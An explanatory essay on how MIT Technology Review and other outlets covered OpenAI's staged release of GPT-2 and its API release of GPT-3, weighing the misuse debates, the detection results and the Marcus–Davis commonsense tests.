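# MIT Technology Review's coverage of GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019 to 2020

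## What were GPT-2 and GPT-3, and how did OpenAI release them?

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of a text and can therefore write text. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 for nine months, citing fear of misuse. It kept GPT-3 on its own computers and let approved users use it over the internet. *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covered both releases as they happened.

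### Predicting the next word

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives the example "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend". A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. A good one gives "Bob" a high probability and spreads the rest over words such as "in" or "yesterday", which would also make sense. To write, the program picks one of the likely words, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

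The units are in fact tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and could take at most 1,024 of them into account at once. Formally, the model treats the probability of a text as a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* describes how Radford, Wu and colleagues collected the text for GPT-2. They gathered the pages behind 45 million links on the website Reddit that had each earned at least three "karma" points from other users, then reduced these to slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

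It is less obvious why such a model should be able to answer a question. Radford and colleagues' explanation is that the web contains many tasks along with their solutions. For example, one page in their collection said that the word "perfume" sounds better in French, then gave the French word, "parfum". Predicting that last word requires some French. More generally, a question and its answer are both text, so a model that predicted all text perfectly would also predict the answers perfectly. Real models are far from perfect, so researchers have to test whether they learn anything useful this way.

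Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 by giving it prompts, text for the model to continue, that would naturally be followed by the result they wanted. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after a news article. This is internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", which people often put before a summary. GPT-2 then produced something resembling a summary, though it muddled details such as how many cars had been in a crash. Without the hint, its score on a standard measure of summary quality fell by 6.4 points, which is decent evidence that the hint prompted the model to summarize. For translation, they supplied pairs of English and French sentences. GPT-2 had seen only about 10 megabytes of French, because the researchers had tried to filter out non-English pages. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations.

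To test GPT-2 on factual questions, OpenAI's researchers gave it a few questions with answers, followed by a new question. It answered 4.1% correctly on a set of real search queries. Asked who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, it answered Charles Darwin, with a probability of 83.4%. Asked for the largest US state by land area, it answered California, with a probability of 59.2%, though the correct answer is Alaska. Training raises the probability of text that resembles the training text, and it favors true statements only to the extent that they make that text easier to predict.

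If a prompt reads like the opening of a news report, the most likely continuation is more of the report, with officials, place names and quotations, whether or not the events happened. One sample in the GPT-2 paper is a news article about the discovery of talking unicorns. OpenAI estimated that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

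### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in a blog post, *Better language models and their implications*. It also released the research paper, code for generating text, and the smallest of the four versions it had trained. It held back the dataset, the training code and the weights of the full model. The weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

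The post listed four kinds of misuse that OpenAI could foresee:

- misleading news articles
- impersonation of other people online
- automated production of abusive or faked posts for social media
- automated production of spam and phishing messages

OpenAI called the decision to withhold the model "an experiment" and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had long argued about what to publish, and hoped to start a similar discussion in AI. It conceded that some outsiders had the skill to rebuild the model from the published description, but thought that withholding the weights would limit how many groups did so at first and leave more time for that discussion. OpenAI promised to return to the subject in six months.

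OpenAI's February text gave no timetable for further releases. OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in a May update, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models, with time after each stage to study the effects. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, later described the whole sequence from February onwards as a staged release. Its timeline gives the following steps.

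| Date | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training text, a first tool for detecting GPT-2's output |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models |
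| November 2019 | 1,558 million (about 1.5 billion) | 100% | Updated report, a stronger detection model |

The percentages are based on the 1,558 million parameters that OpenAI gave for the full model in August. The original paper lists the four model sizes as 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters, but OpenAI later explained in the notes to its published code that these counts were wrong. The correction barely changes the percentages.

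The number of parameters in a smaller version of GPT-2 is also a poor guide to how much of the full model's ability it has. OpenAI reported with the final release that Cornell University researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The half-size model scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

From May, OpenAI shared the larger versions that it had not yet published with selected partners. By August it had four research partners: Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Some arrangements gave the partner a copy of the model, and others gave it a secure connection for drawing samples. The template agreement, which Solaiman and colleagues summarise, limited the partner to approved research and forbade passing the model on. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before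 submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds.

Meanwhile, the reason for withholding the full model was getting weaker. In its August post, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups who had rebuilt GPT-2 from the published description. OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, the same day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). By then others had published larger language models, and OpenAI said it was releasing the full model partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

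### GPT-3

GPT-3's design was mostly that of a much bigger GPT-2. Brown and colleagues kept the same architecture except for one change to how the network's layers relate distant parts of a text, and they doubled the length of text the model could take into account, to 2,048 tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 112 times as many as the full GPT-2.

GPT-3 was also trained on more text than GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a discussion among researchers about GPT-3, gives the amounts as 570 gigabytes for GPT-3 and 40 for GPT-2. The true gap was somewhat larger, because the 570 gigabytes included only filtered text from one source, the web archive Common Crawl. Brown and colleagues added an expanded version of the Reddit-based collection, two sets of books and English Wikipedia.

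What set the paper apart was the way it put the model to work. The usual method at the time was fine-tuning: a developer took a trained language model and trained it further on thousands of examples of one task, which changed its parameters. Brown and colleagues left the parameters alone and put the examples in the prompt. To get a single missing word out of GPT-3, they showed it several completed cases in the same format:

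*Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend \_\_\_. → Bob*

They then added a new sentence with a gap and an arrow. The most likely continuation of such a list is one word that fills the gap, so the model can infer from the examples what kind of answer to give. On a test of this type, the examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86%.

Brown and colleagues called this "few-shot" learning when the prompt held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. They called it "one-shot" with one example and "zero-shot" with only an instruction. The word "learning" can mislead, because nothing in the model changes and the effect disappears when the prompt is removed. The paper leaves open whether GPT-3 picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Either way, people who could not program could now get the model to do a new task by typing a few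 lines, which is largely why outsiders found so many uses for it so quickly.

### Downloading a model and renting one

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI announced that it would offer GPT-3 through an API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet. The user sends a prompt to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and return the continuation. The service began as a private beta, a test period open only to approved applicants. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described it as free for two months.

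The beta began in June, and the launch post already named companies that were taking part, including Reddit. Some accounts date it to July, when a wider group of individual users seems to have gained access. Will Douglas Heaven reported in *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, which the magazine published on 20 July, that OpenAI had begun letting in selected applicants the week before and planned to turn the service into a paid subscription later in the year. In September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

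Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without asking permission, retrain it on any text and hand out copies. The developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. The full GPT-2 model has been available to download since November 2019. With API access, the developer keeps the weights, can monitor how customers use the model and can cut off their access.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing the API. The first was that it would bring in money for research. The second was that few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. The third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it could still change who had access. It reviewed each application before the customer could put it into service, and looked hardest at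 those that would let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. Customers could fine-tune a model on their own examples, but only through OpenAI's service.

OpenAI's control over GPT-3 meant that outside researchers could not inspect its parameters or return to a fixed copy. OpenAI told users that it was constantly upgrading the technology, so a response published in July might not be reproducible by December.

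The control also lasts only as long as the weights stay secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a study of how developers release their models, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022, its maker, Stability AI, offered access to a hosted version and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

### The magazine and its reporters

*MIT Technology Review* dates from 1899 and writes about new technology for a general readership. Three of its journalists wrote the main articles on OpenAI's language models in these two years. Will Knight was the magazine's senior editor for AI when GPT-2 appeared and moved to *Wired* later in 2019. Karen Hao reported on AI for the magazine and afterwards wrote *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI. Will Douglas Heaven, also a senior editor for AI, covered GPT-3. The articles are:

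- 14 February 2019: Will Knight, *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news*, on the announcement of GPT-2
- 29 August 2019: Karen Hao, *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, on the release of the half-size model
- 17 February 2020: Karen Hao, *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world*, a profile of the company
- 20 July 2020: Will Douglas Heaven, *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*, on the first weeks of GPT-3 in outside hands

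## How did the magazine report the withholding of GPT-2?

Will Knight's article of 14 February 2019 opens with a fictional news story that GPT-2 generated. The prompt was "Russia has declared war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally", and the model continued with Trump firing a missile into the air. It added a Russian statement about the missile's trajectory, a White House complaint about a treaty violation, and some background on a real event, Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. The story is muddled, since the White House blames Russia for a violation after an American launch, but it is written like a wire report, and a hurried reader could take it for one.

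### Fake news and gibberish

Knight told readers of *MIT Technology Review* that the program could invent realistic-seeming news reports "on any topic you give it". Later in the article, he wrote that the output was often superficially coherent gibberish or text clearly cribbed from online news. That is closer to OpenAI's own estimate that only about half the samples were reasonable, even on familiar subjects.

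The article's headline was *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news*, but its original web address refers to fake news, bogus tweets "and plenty of gibberish". News sites often generate the address from a working headline, so an editor may well have dropped the gibberish phrase before publication.

OpenAI had let the magazine try the tool. Knight did not report how many prompts the magazine tried or how many results it threw away, so it is hard to tell how typical the war story was. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that it had hand-picked the samples it published, though it thought them fairly representative.

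Knight got two technical details wrong. He wrote that OpenAI had fed the system 45 million web pages, but that was the number of links Radford and colleagues started with. Cleaning left about 8 million documents, the figure OpenAI used in its announcement. Knight also wrote that the program did not need "labeled or curated text". The program needed no labels, but OpenAI chose pages that Reddit users had voted for and described them as curated by humans.

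Most of the article is about misuse. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Knight that the researchers had quickly found it easy to get malicious-looking text out of the model. Clark expected the technology to mature in "one or two years" and said it could then be used for disinformation or propaganda. Knight suggested it could produce climate-denying news reports, scandalous exposés during an election, and perhaps text optimized for particular groups or even individuals. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, was the only doubter. He liked the research but pointed out that people can easily write fake news without AI.

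Socher was right about that, but the worry was largely about cost. Kahn (2019), in *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI*, a Bloomberg story, noted that people still had to write the false stories Russia spread around the 2016 US election. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, gave a better example in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Someone had flooded the US communications regulator with fake public comments against net neutrality, which could be identified as fake because nearly all of them followed the same few templates. Paying people to write varied comments would have been slow and expensive. A language model could cheaply produce any number of short, varied ones, and they would not need to be very good.

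Knight covered the withholding in a single sentence, explaining that OpenAI would publish only a "simplified version" because of its concerns about misuse. In its announcement, OpenAI also admitted that other researchers could rebuild the model and said it was unsure whether the decision was right. The article left out both points, which a reader would need to judge whether withholding made sense.

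In an explainer the magazine published later that month, Karen Hao attributed GPT-2's fluency to more data rather than a new technique. This was accurate, though the larger model also mattered. OpenAI called GPT-2 a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. This bears on the withholding because anyone with enough text and computing power can repeat a scale-up, whereas a laboratory can sometimes keep a new technique secret.

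### How other outlets framed it

Some competitors stressed the danger more than Knight did. The Guardian headlined its report *New AI fake text generator may be too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), and ran a column telling readers to brace for "the robot apocalypse". *Wired* called GPT-2 "too dangerous to make public". OpenAI's announcement refers to "concerns about malicious applications" but does not contain the words "too dangerous". VentureBeat (2019), which had also tried the tool, put GPT-2's test results in its headline instead of the danger. Knight's article falls in between, because its headline is about a risk but the article includes a skeptic and an admission that the tool often failed.

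Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the story deserved less attention. In a post on the blog *Approximately Correct* (2019), he called the results "interesting but not surprising" and blamed a news cycle in which overworked journalists rely on the blogs of famous laboratories. He suspected that OpenAI had orchestrated the coverage because the big stories appeared at the same time as its press release. Knight's article is consistent with that suspicion. It came out on the day of the announcement, so OpenAI must have given the magazine access beforehand. Such early access is common in science journalism, but it leaves reporters little time to find critics.

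One of Lipton's readers, who directed a research center at Northwestern University and had published on machine learning decades earlier, reasonably replied that the progress specialists saw as routine was new to nearly everyone else. This reader had not known that programs could now write long, coherent passages.

### Hao's report in August

Hao's second article appeared on 29 August 2019, after OpenAI had released the half-size model and its own report on the episode. The headline called GPT-2 a "fake-news-spewing AI", but the article was more balanced. Hao listed harmless uses, such as completing computer code and correcting grammar, and quoted four outsiders with differing views of the staged release. *How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019), a newsletter item on OpenAI's report, mostly passed on its findings.

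Hao repeatedly wrote that OpenAI had withheld the "code". OpenAI had published code for generating text in February, and its staged release mainly concerned the weights. Outsiders who wanted the full model had to pay to train it again, but the method was already public.

Hao wrote that, in a Cornell University study, people "on average" took GPT-2's text for real news "nearly as often" as articles from the *New York Times*. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who ran the study, had asked people whether articles were credible. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's text credible, compared with 83% for the real *Times* article. Those figures support "nearly as often" but not "on average", since the 72% came from a single group. Finding an article credible is also not quite the same as believing that a newspaper published it.

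In the full report, Solaiman and colleagues gave somewhat different figures of about 66% for the 355-million-parameter model and around 75% for the two larger ones, which was statistically similar to the figure for the *Times*. They also disclosed, as Hao did not, that a person had generated text with GPT-2 and selected some of it to show to the participants. OpenAI defended this as a simulation of disinformation operations, whose staff would choose the best material.

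That defense is sensible for an operation with staff, but it makes the study weak evidence for the mass production in Knight's headline. If a person has to read several drafts to find a good one, the model reduces the labor but does not eliminate it. The study shows that GPT-2 could produce a convincing article with human help. The Cornell percentages do not measure how convincing its unselected output would have been.

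Hao mentioned that researchers had begun working on detection but didn't give their results, which were discouraging. OpenAI first tried a simple detector based on which words and pairs of words a text contained. On unrestricted output, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, so detection got harder as the models improved. In August, OpenAI put the accuracy of the best current methods in the low to mid-90s percent, and in November it released a detector that was about 95% accurate. It thought a system in real use would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

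To see why 95% is too low, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of text would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI added that a determined user could fine-tune the model, which lowered the detectors' accuracy. It recommended combining detectors with human judgment and information about where a text came from.

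Hao reported that OpenAI had not yet found any attempts to misuse GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues wrote much the same, but they had found people discussing misuse on public forums. These people seemed to have little technical skill, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed their interest to the media attention after the February announcement. Coverage of the danger may therefore have attracted some would-be abusers. In November OpenAI again said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

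### Did the delay buy useful time?

OpenAI's main argument for withholding GPT-2 was that doing so would give others time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by Stanford researchers, lists the purposes as testing the model for bias, preparing for misuse, and letting society adapt. Zelikman hoped that lawmakers would use the time too.

Lipton objected that GPT-2 was an ordinary step that dozens of good laboratories might have taken within a month or two, so withholding it achieved nothing. Zelikman agreed that someone would probably post an equivalent model within a few months. He also conceded that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from faking public opinion could pay for a model of their own.

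On 22 August 2019, about six months after OpenAI said it would withhold the full GPT-2, Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, both from Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. Cohen, whom Hao interviewed, had recently finished a master's degree there. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. Two days earlier, OpenAI had written that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size. So when Hao's article described the full GPT-2 as still unreleased, readers could already download a close substitute.

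A state propaganda agency could easily afford $50,000. The delay held back people without the money or skill to train a large model, such as small-time spammers, but also students and hobbyists. Zelikman quoted Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher, who thought the company had acted responsibly but was sad that "tinkerers" could not build on GPT-2.

It is also unclear how much safer the public was with only the smaller versions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought the "too dangerous" headlines were overwrought. But after typing "Vaccines have been shown to cause autism" into an online demonstration of a reduced GPT-2, Mitchell called the resulting passage "stunningly articulate — and terrifying". A determined user may not have needed the full model to produce short pieces of misinformation.

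During the nine-month delay, OpenAI's partners studied the model, outside groups worked on detection, and OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media in June. When OpenAI released the full model in November, there was still no federal law on machine-written text. The delay seems to have had modest benefits, though its drawbacks were also modest.

### Did withholding help or hinder defenses?

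Cohen told Hao that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The reasoning was that a large language model is the best tool for spotting its own text. Evidence for this came from Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news built by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington. Its developers found that Grover was the best detector of its own articles.

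OpenAI had partly answered this objection in May, when it published about 250,000 samples from each version of GPT-2, including the full version, under each of its settings. Researchers could train a detector on these without having the weights. Later results also went against Cohen. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector based on RoBERTa, a Facebook model designed for analyzing text, did better than one based on a GPT-2 model of similar size. But the samples did not help anyone study fine-tuned versions of the full model, which were harder to detect. Until November, only OpenAI's partners, such as the University of Texas at Austin, and people who had built their own copy could do that work.

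Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient and a researcher at Stanford, thought the best defense was an informed public. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict access to uranium. But a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop has done little damage because everyone knows about it.

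Zelikman doubted that the comparison carried over to text. People mostly use photographs to back up something they have said in words, so they can become suspicious of photographs and still communicate. If they had to distrust all writing by strangers, they would need a substitute, and the options were unattractive. Websites could verify every user's identity, which would end anonymity, or people could listen only to those they already trusted, which would make open forums pointless. Zelikman quoted a similar warning from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, who had told The Verge that plausible machine-written prose could "drown out all other speech".

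Zhang's argument supports publicity better than it supports releasing the weights. OpenAI had announced what GPT-2 could do, newspapers had repeated it around the world, and from May anyone could try the smaller versions on a website called Talk to Transformer. Zhang believed that openly available models would reach people who never read research blogs. This is plausible, but a hosted demonstration also reaches many of those people. Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than the titles of their essays suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for some deceptive technologies and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date, while Zelikman favored giving the model to non-profit researchers under contract.

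### A precedent or a publicity stunt?

Clark argued in Hao's August article that if researchers ever build artificial general intelligence, they will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI had to create some because there were none. This defense did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought that the staged release had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, which was easy to replicate, but that it could set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Peter Eckersley called it "a useful experiment".

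Several of these people had a connection to the subject. Hao disclosed that Eckersley worked for the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, and that Etzioni's institute had staged the release of Grover. She did not mention that Solaiman and colleagues had thanked Huyen for feedback on their report. The omission is minor, especially as Huyen was partly critical.

The harshest critics thought the precedent was bad. Lipton reported that Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher, had accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Lipton thought OpenAI's concern might well be sincere, but that a publicity campaign was the wrong way to start a serious discussion of risk. One reader replied that OpenAI had openly said it expected replication and wanted to start a discussion. Lipton answered that trying to address an objection is different from answering it convincingly.

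The precedent caught on to some extent. By August 2019, according to OpenAI, the Allen Institute and the software company Hugging Face had explicitly adopted similar approaches. The Israeli startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator equivalent in size to models already public. In 2021 the Stanford researchers proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that outside auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing theirs. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* still recommended staged release, among other methods, in 2023, while noting that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. This evidence supports Clark and Huyen better than anything that happened to GPT-2 itself.

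### Clark's forecast

Clark had told Knight that the technology could be used for disinformation within one or two years, and he was right about its capability. In May 2020, fifteen months later, Brown and colleagues reported that people could tell short news articles written by GPT-3 from human-written ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

Evidence about real campaigns is harder to judge. In June 2025 NPR reported that OpenAI had shut down covert operations tied to China and other countries that were using its models. Ben Nimmo, who investigated such operations for OpenAI, told NPR that using AI had generally not brought them more engagement. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia* (2025), a newsletter item, objected that NPR's only sources were Nimmo and OpenAI's own reports, which allowed the company to present itself as the good guy. OpenAI can observe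 people who use models on its own computers, but not a propagandist who has downloaded another developer's weights.

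## Was GPT-3 "completely mindless"?

Will Douglas Heaven mentioned misinformation in half a sentence of *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, which the magazine published on 20 July 2020. Most of the article is about what early users had made with GPT-3 and whether it amounted to intelligence.

Arram Sabeti, a developer and artist, had used GPT-3 to write short stories, songs, press releases and technical manuals. Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with machine learning, gave it the title "The importance of being on Twitter", the name of the English humorist Jerome K. Jerome and the word "It". GPT-3 wrote a story whose narrator goes to the seaside and finds the place "twittering like a starling-cage". Sharif Shameem, a web developer, used it to generate web-page layouts from descriptions such as "a button that looks like a watermelon". Because users chose which results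 to share, these examples show GPT-3 at its best but not how often it failed.

Heaven then made four negative claims:

- GPT-3's versatility came from "excellent engineering, not genuine smarts".
- Its "ridiculous howlers" revealed a total lack of common sense.
- Even its successes read "more like cut-and-paste jobs than original compositions".
- It "won't bring us closer to true intelligence", according to the subheading.

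The article gives no example of a howler. Its only support is a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-3 "sometimes makes very silly mistakes" and that the hype was "way too much". The first claim is also odd, since anyone who built an intelligent machine would presumably do it by excellent engineering.

Heaven admitted that "exactly what's going on inside GPT-3 isn't clear", then suggested that it seemed to work like a scrapbook, gluing together snippets from the internet. The two statements are compatible because the second is hedged with "seems", but the headline's "completely" is not hedged, and a reader can't tell from a piece of text whether the program that wrote it was copying. Heaven's best example, an imitation of Jerome writing about Twitter, counts against literal copying because Jerome died in 1927 and never wrote about Twitter.

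"Mindless" could mean that nothing behind the words understands or experiences anything, or that the program can't be trusted to get things right. A pocket calculator is very reliable without understanding anything, and a tired student who understands addition can still get sums wrong. So blunders are direct evidence about competence but only indirect evidence about understanding. None of the tests below provides evidence about whether GPT-3 had experiences.

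### The grape juice test

On 22 August the magazine ran a harsher and better-supported attack, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, by two outside contributors, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2020). Marcus is a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and Davis is a computer scientist at New York University. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts.

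In their best-known prompt, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay. You can't smell it because you have a cold, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 wrote this because such a sentence often follows phrases like "You are very thirsty. So you drink it." They said GPT-3 had learned how words go together and "nothing more", and that it never determined whether grape juice is safe. They described its method as "something like a massive act of cutting and pasting".

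The complete results, which Marcus and Davis (2020) published as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, give some support to this explanation. Summers-Stay ran most prompts both at a "temperature" of zero, where GPT-3 always picks the most likely next token, and at a setting that allowed some randomness. In GPT-3's continuations at temperature zero, the drinker ended up in the hospital after drinking suntan lotion or a teaspoon of bleach, but died after drinking grape juice. The form of the story apparently affected the outcome more than the drink did.

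The list also shows that GPT-3 followed the death in the grape juice story with a moral, which was to make sure you know what you are drinking. It seems to have been writing a cautionary tale. This makes the continuation weaker evidence for Marcus and Davis's suggestion that GPT-3 took grape juice for a poison, though a person finishing the same tale would probably have chosen a more plausible accident.

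Marcus and Davis anticipated the objection that a different wording would have worked, so they tried one. In the new prompt, they explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others fine, told the same story, and offered two answers, "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". GPT-3 correctly chose the second. But they argued that a user has "no way of knowing in advance" which wording will produce the right answer.

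This is a good reply if the question is whether to rely on GPT-3. It is a weaker argument that GPT-3 lacked the relevant knowledge, because a program may contain information that only some prompts bring out. But the reworded prompt isn't strong evidence of knowledge either, since guessing at random between two answers would be right half the time.

*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more telling case. It gave GPT-3 questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2, but framed them as a conversation with Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt described as very smart and as answering correctly. GPT-3 answered all of them well, including how many cookies there are on two plates with one cookie each. One would expect a program that predicts likely text to write correct answers for a famous physicist, and also to continue a story about a careless drinker with a disaster.

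### Half right

Of the 157 tests on the full list, Marcus and Davis scored 71 (45%) as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They rightly called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it answered sensibly, without recording how many. The true success rate on prompts of this kind was presumably higher than 45%.

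The essay printed six failures and, apart from the reworded prompt, no successes. GPT-3 had succeeded on at least two of the six prompts at the other temperature setting. In one, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. At temperature zero GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half, and with some randomness it proposed taking the table apart. In another, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. The essay printed a continuation that drifted to the Cremation Association of North America. At temperature zero, the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which Marcus and Davis scored as a success. The essay linked to the full list, but a reader who didn't follow the link would have formed too low an opinion of GPT-3.

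Still, the pairs of answers are good evidence for the essay's main point, that GPT-3 was unreliable. Asked where you were born if your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo at the time, GPT-3 answered Barcelona at one setting and Tokyo at the other. A program that gets this right half the time has picked up something about childbirth, so Heaven's claim that it had a "total lack" of common sense is too strong, but it is still too unreliable to consult about anything important.

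OpenAI's researchers had also found mixed results. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 82.8% on a multiple-choice test of physical common sense, where guessing would score 50%, but warned that some of the questions might have been in its training text. They also wrote that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in the fridge. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

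Marcus and Davis made one technical mistake that matters to their argument. They wrote that OpenAI had added "a hundred times more input data" since GPT-2 and that this had helped "only a bit". The number of parameters had grown about a hundredfold, but the training text had grown much less.

### Did bigger models fix the mistakes?

In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argued that mistakes like these tend to go away as models get bigger. He tested the version OpenAI offered in 2022 on six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in the magazine. It got four right and one wrong, and one answer was questionable.

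Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. They reran nearly their whole list, at one setting, and counted 40 of 80 answers (50%) as successes, compared with 45% in 2020. One question that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020 was how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join. The new version incorrectly answered five.

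They graded strictly, failing one answer that was fine except for suggesting that a diner without a soup spoon might ask for a fork. They agreed that bizarre answers had become much rarer. In the new answer about grape juice, the drinker survived but was warned that it was "not going to taste great", and they marked this answer as flawed.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a forum post, tested it on 15 of Marcus's problems, some from the magazine and some from his earlier critique of GPT-2. GPT-4 answered all of them correctly. Commenters worried that the problems had been on the internet for years and might have been in the training text. One replied that the published discussions mostly contained GPT-3's wrong answers, so reading them would not obviously teach a model the right ones. Another had changed the details of a couple of problems and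 found that GPT-4 did just as well. That is a small sample, but other evidence points the same way. Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024) gave GPT-4 a standard test of how well people understand a passage, including what it implies. GPT-4 scored slightly higher than people did, but the difference was not statistically significant. On harder passages from admission tests, it did considerably better than the students for whom the tests were designed.

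Marcus had offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many. The two disagreed mainly about what the mistakes meant. Marcus took them as a sign that the models had no "genuine comprehension". Alexander thought the next version would fix most of them, and he was right about the ones in the magazine.

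### Was it cutting and pasting?

The copying claim can be checked, at least for GPT-2. For *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues got access to GPT-2's training text, about 7.7 billion words. They gave the model 1,000 web passages from outside that text and had it write about 1,000 words after each. A sequence of words in the output counted as new if it appeared neither in the training text nor earlier in the same passage. They did the same with the human-written continuations for comparison, because people also repeat common phrases.

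GPT-2 was less original than people over short stretches of text, producing fewer new word pairs, for example. But most of its five-word sequences were new, and its sequences longer than six words were new more often than those in human text. About 64% of its sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared, compared with 61% for people. It also made up words, such as "IKEA-ness", and 96% of them were properly formed.

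In several cases, GPT-2 copied a training passage more than 1,000 words long. McCoy and colleagues suspected that this happened mainly with text that appeared many times in the training set. Otherwise, they rarely found copied sequences of more than ten tokens.

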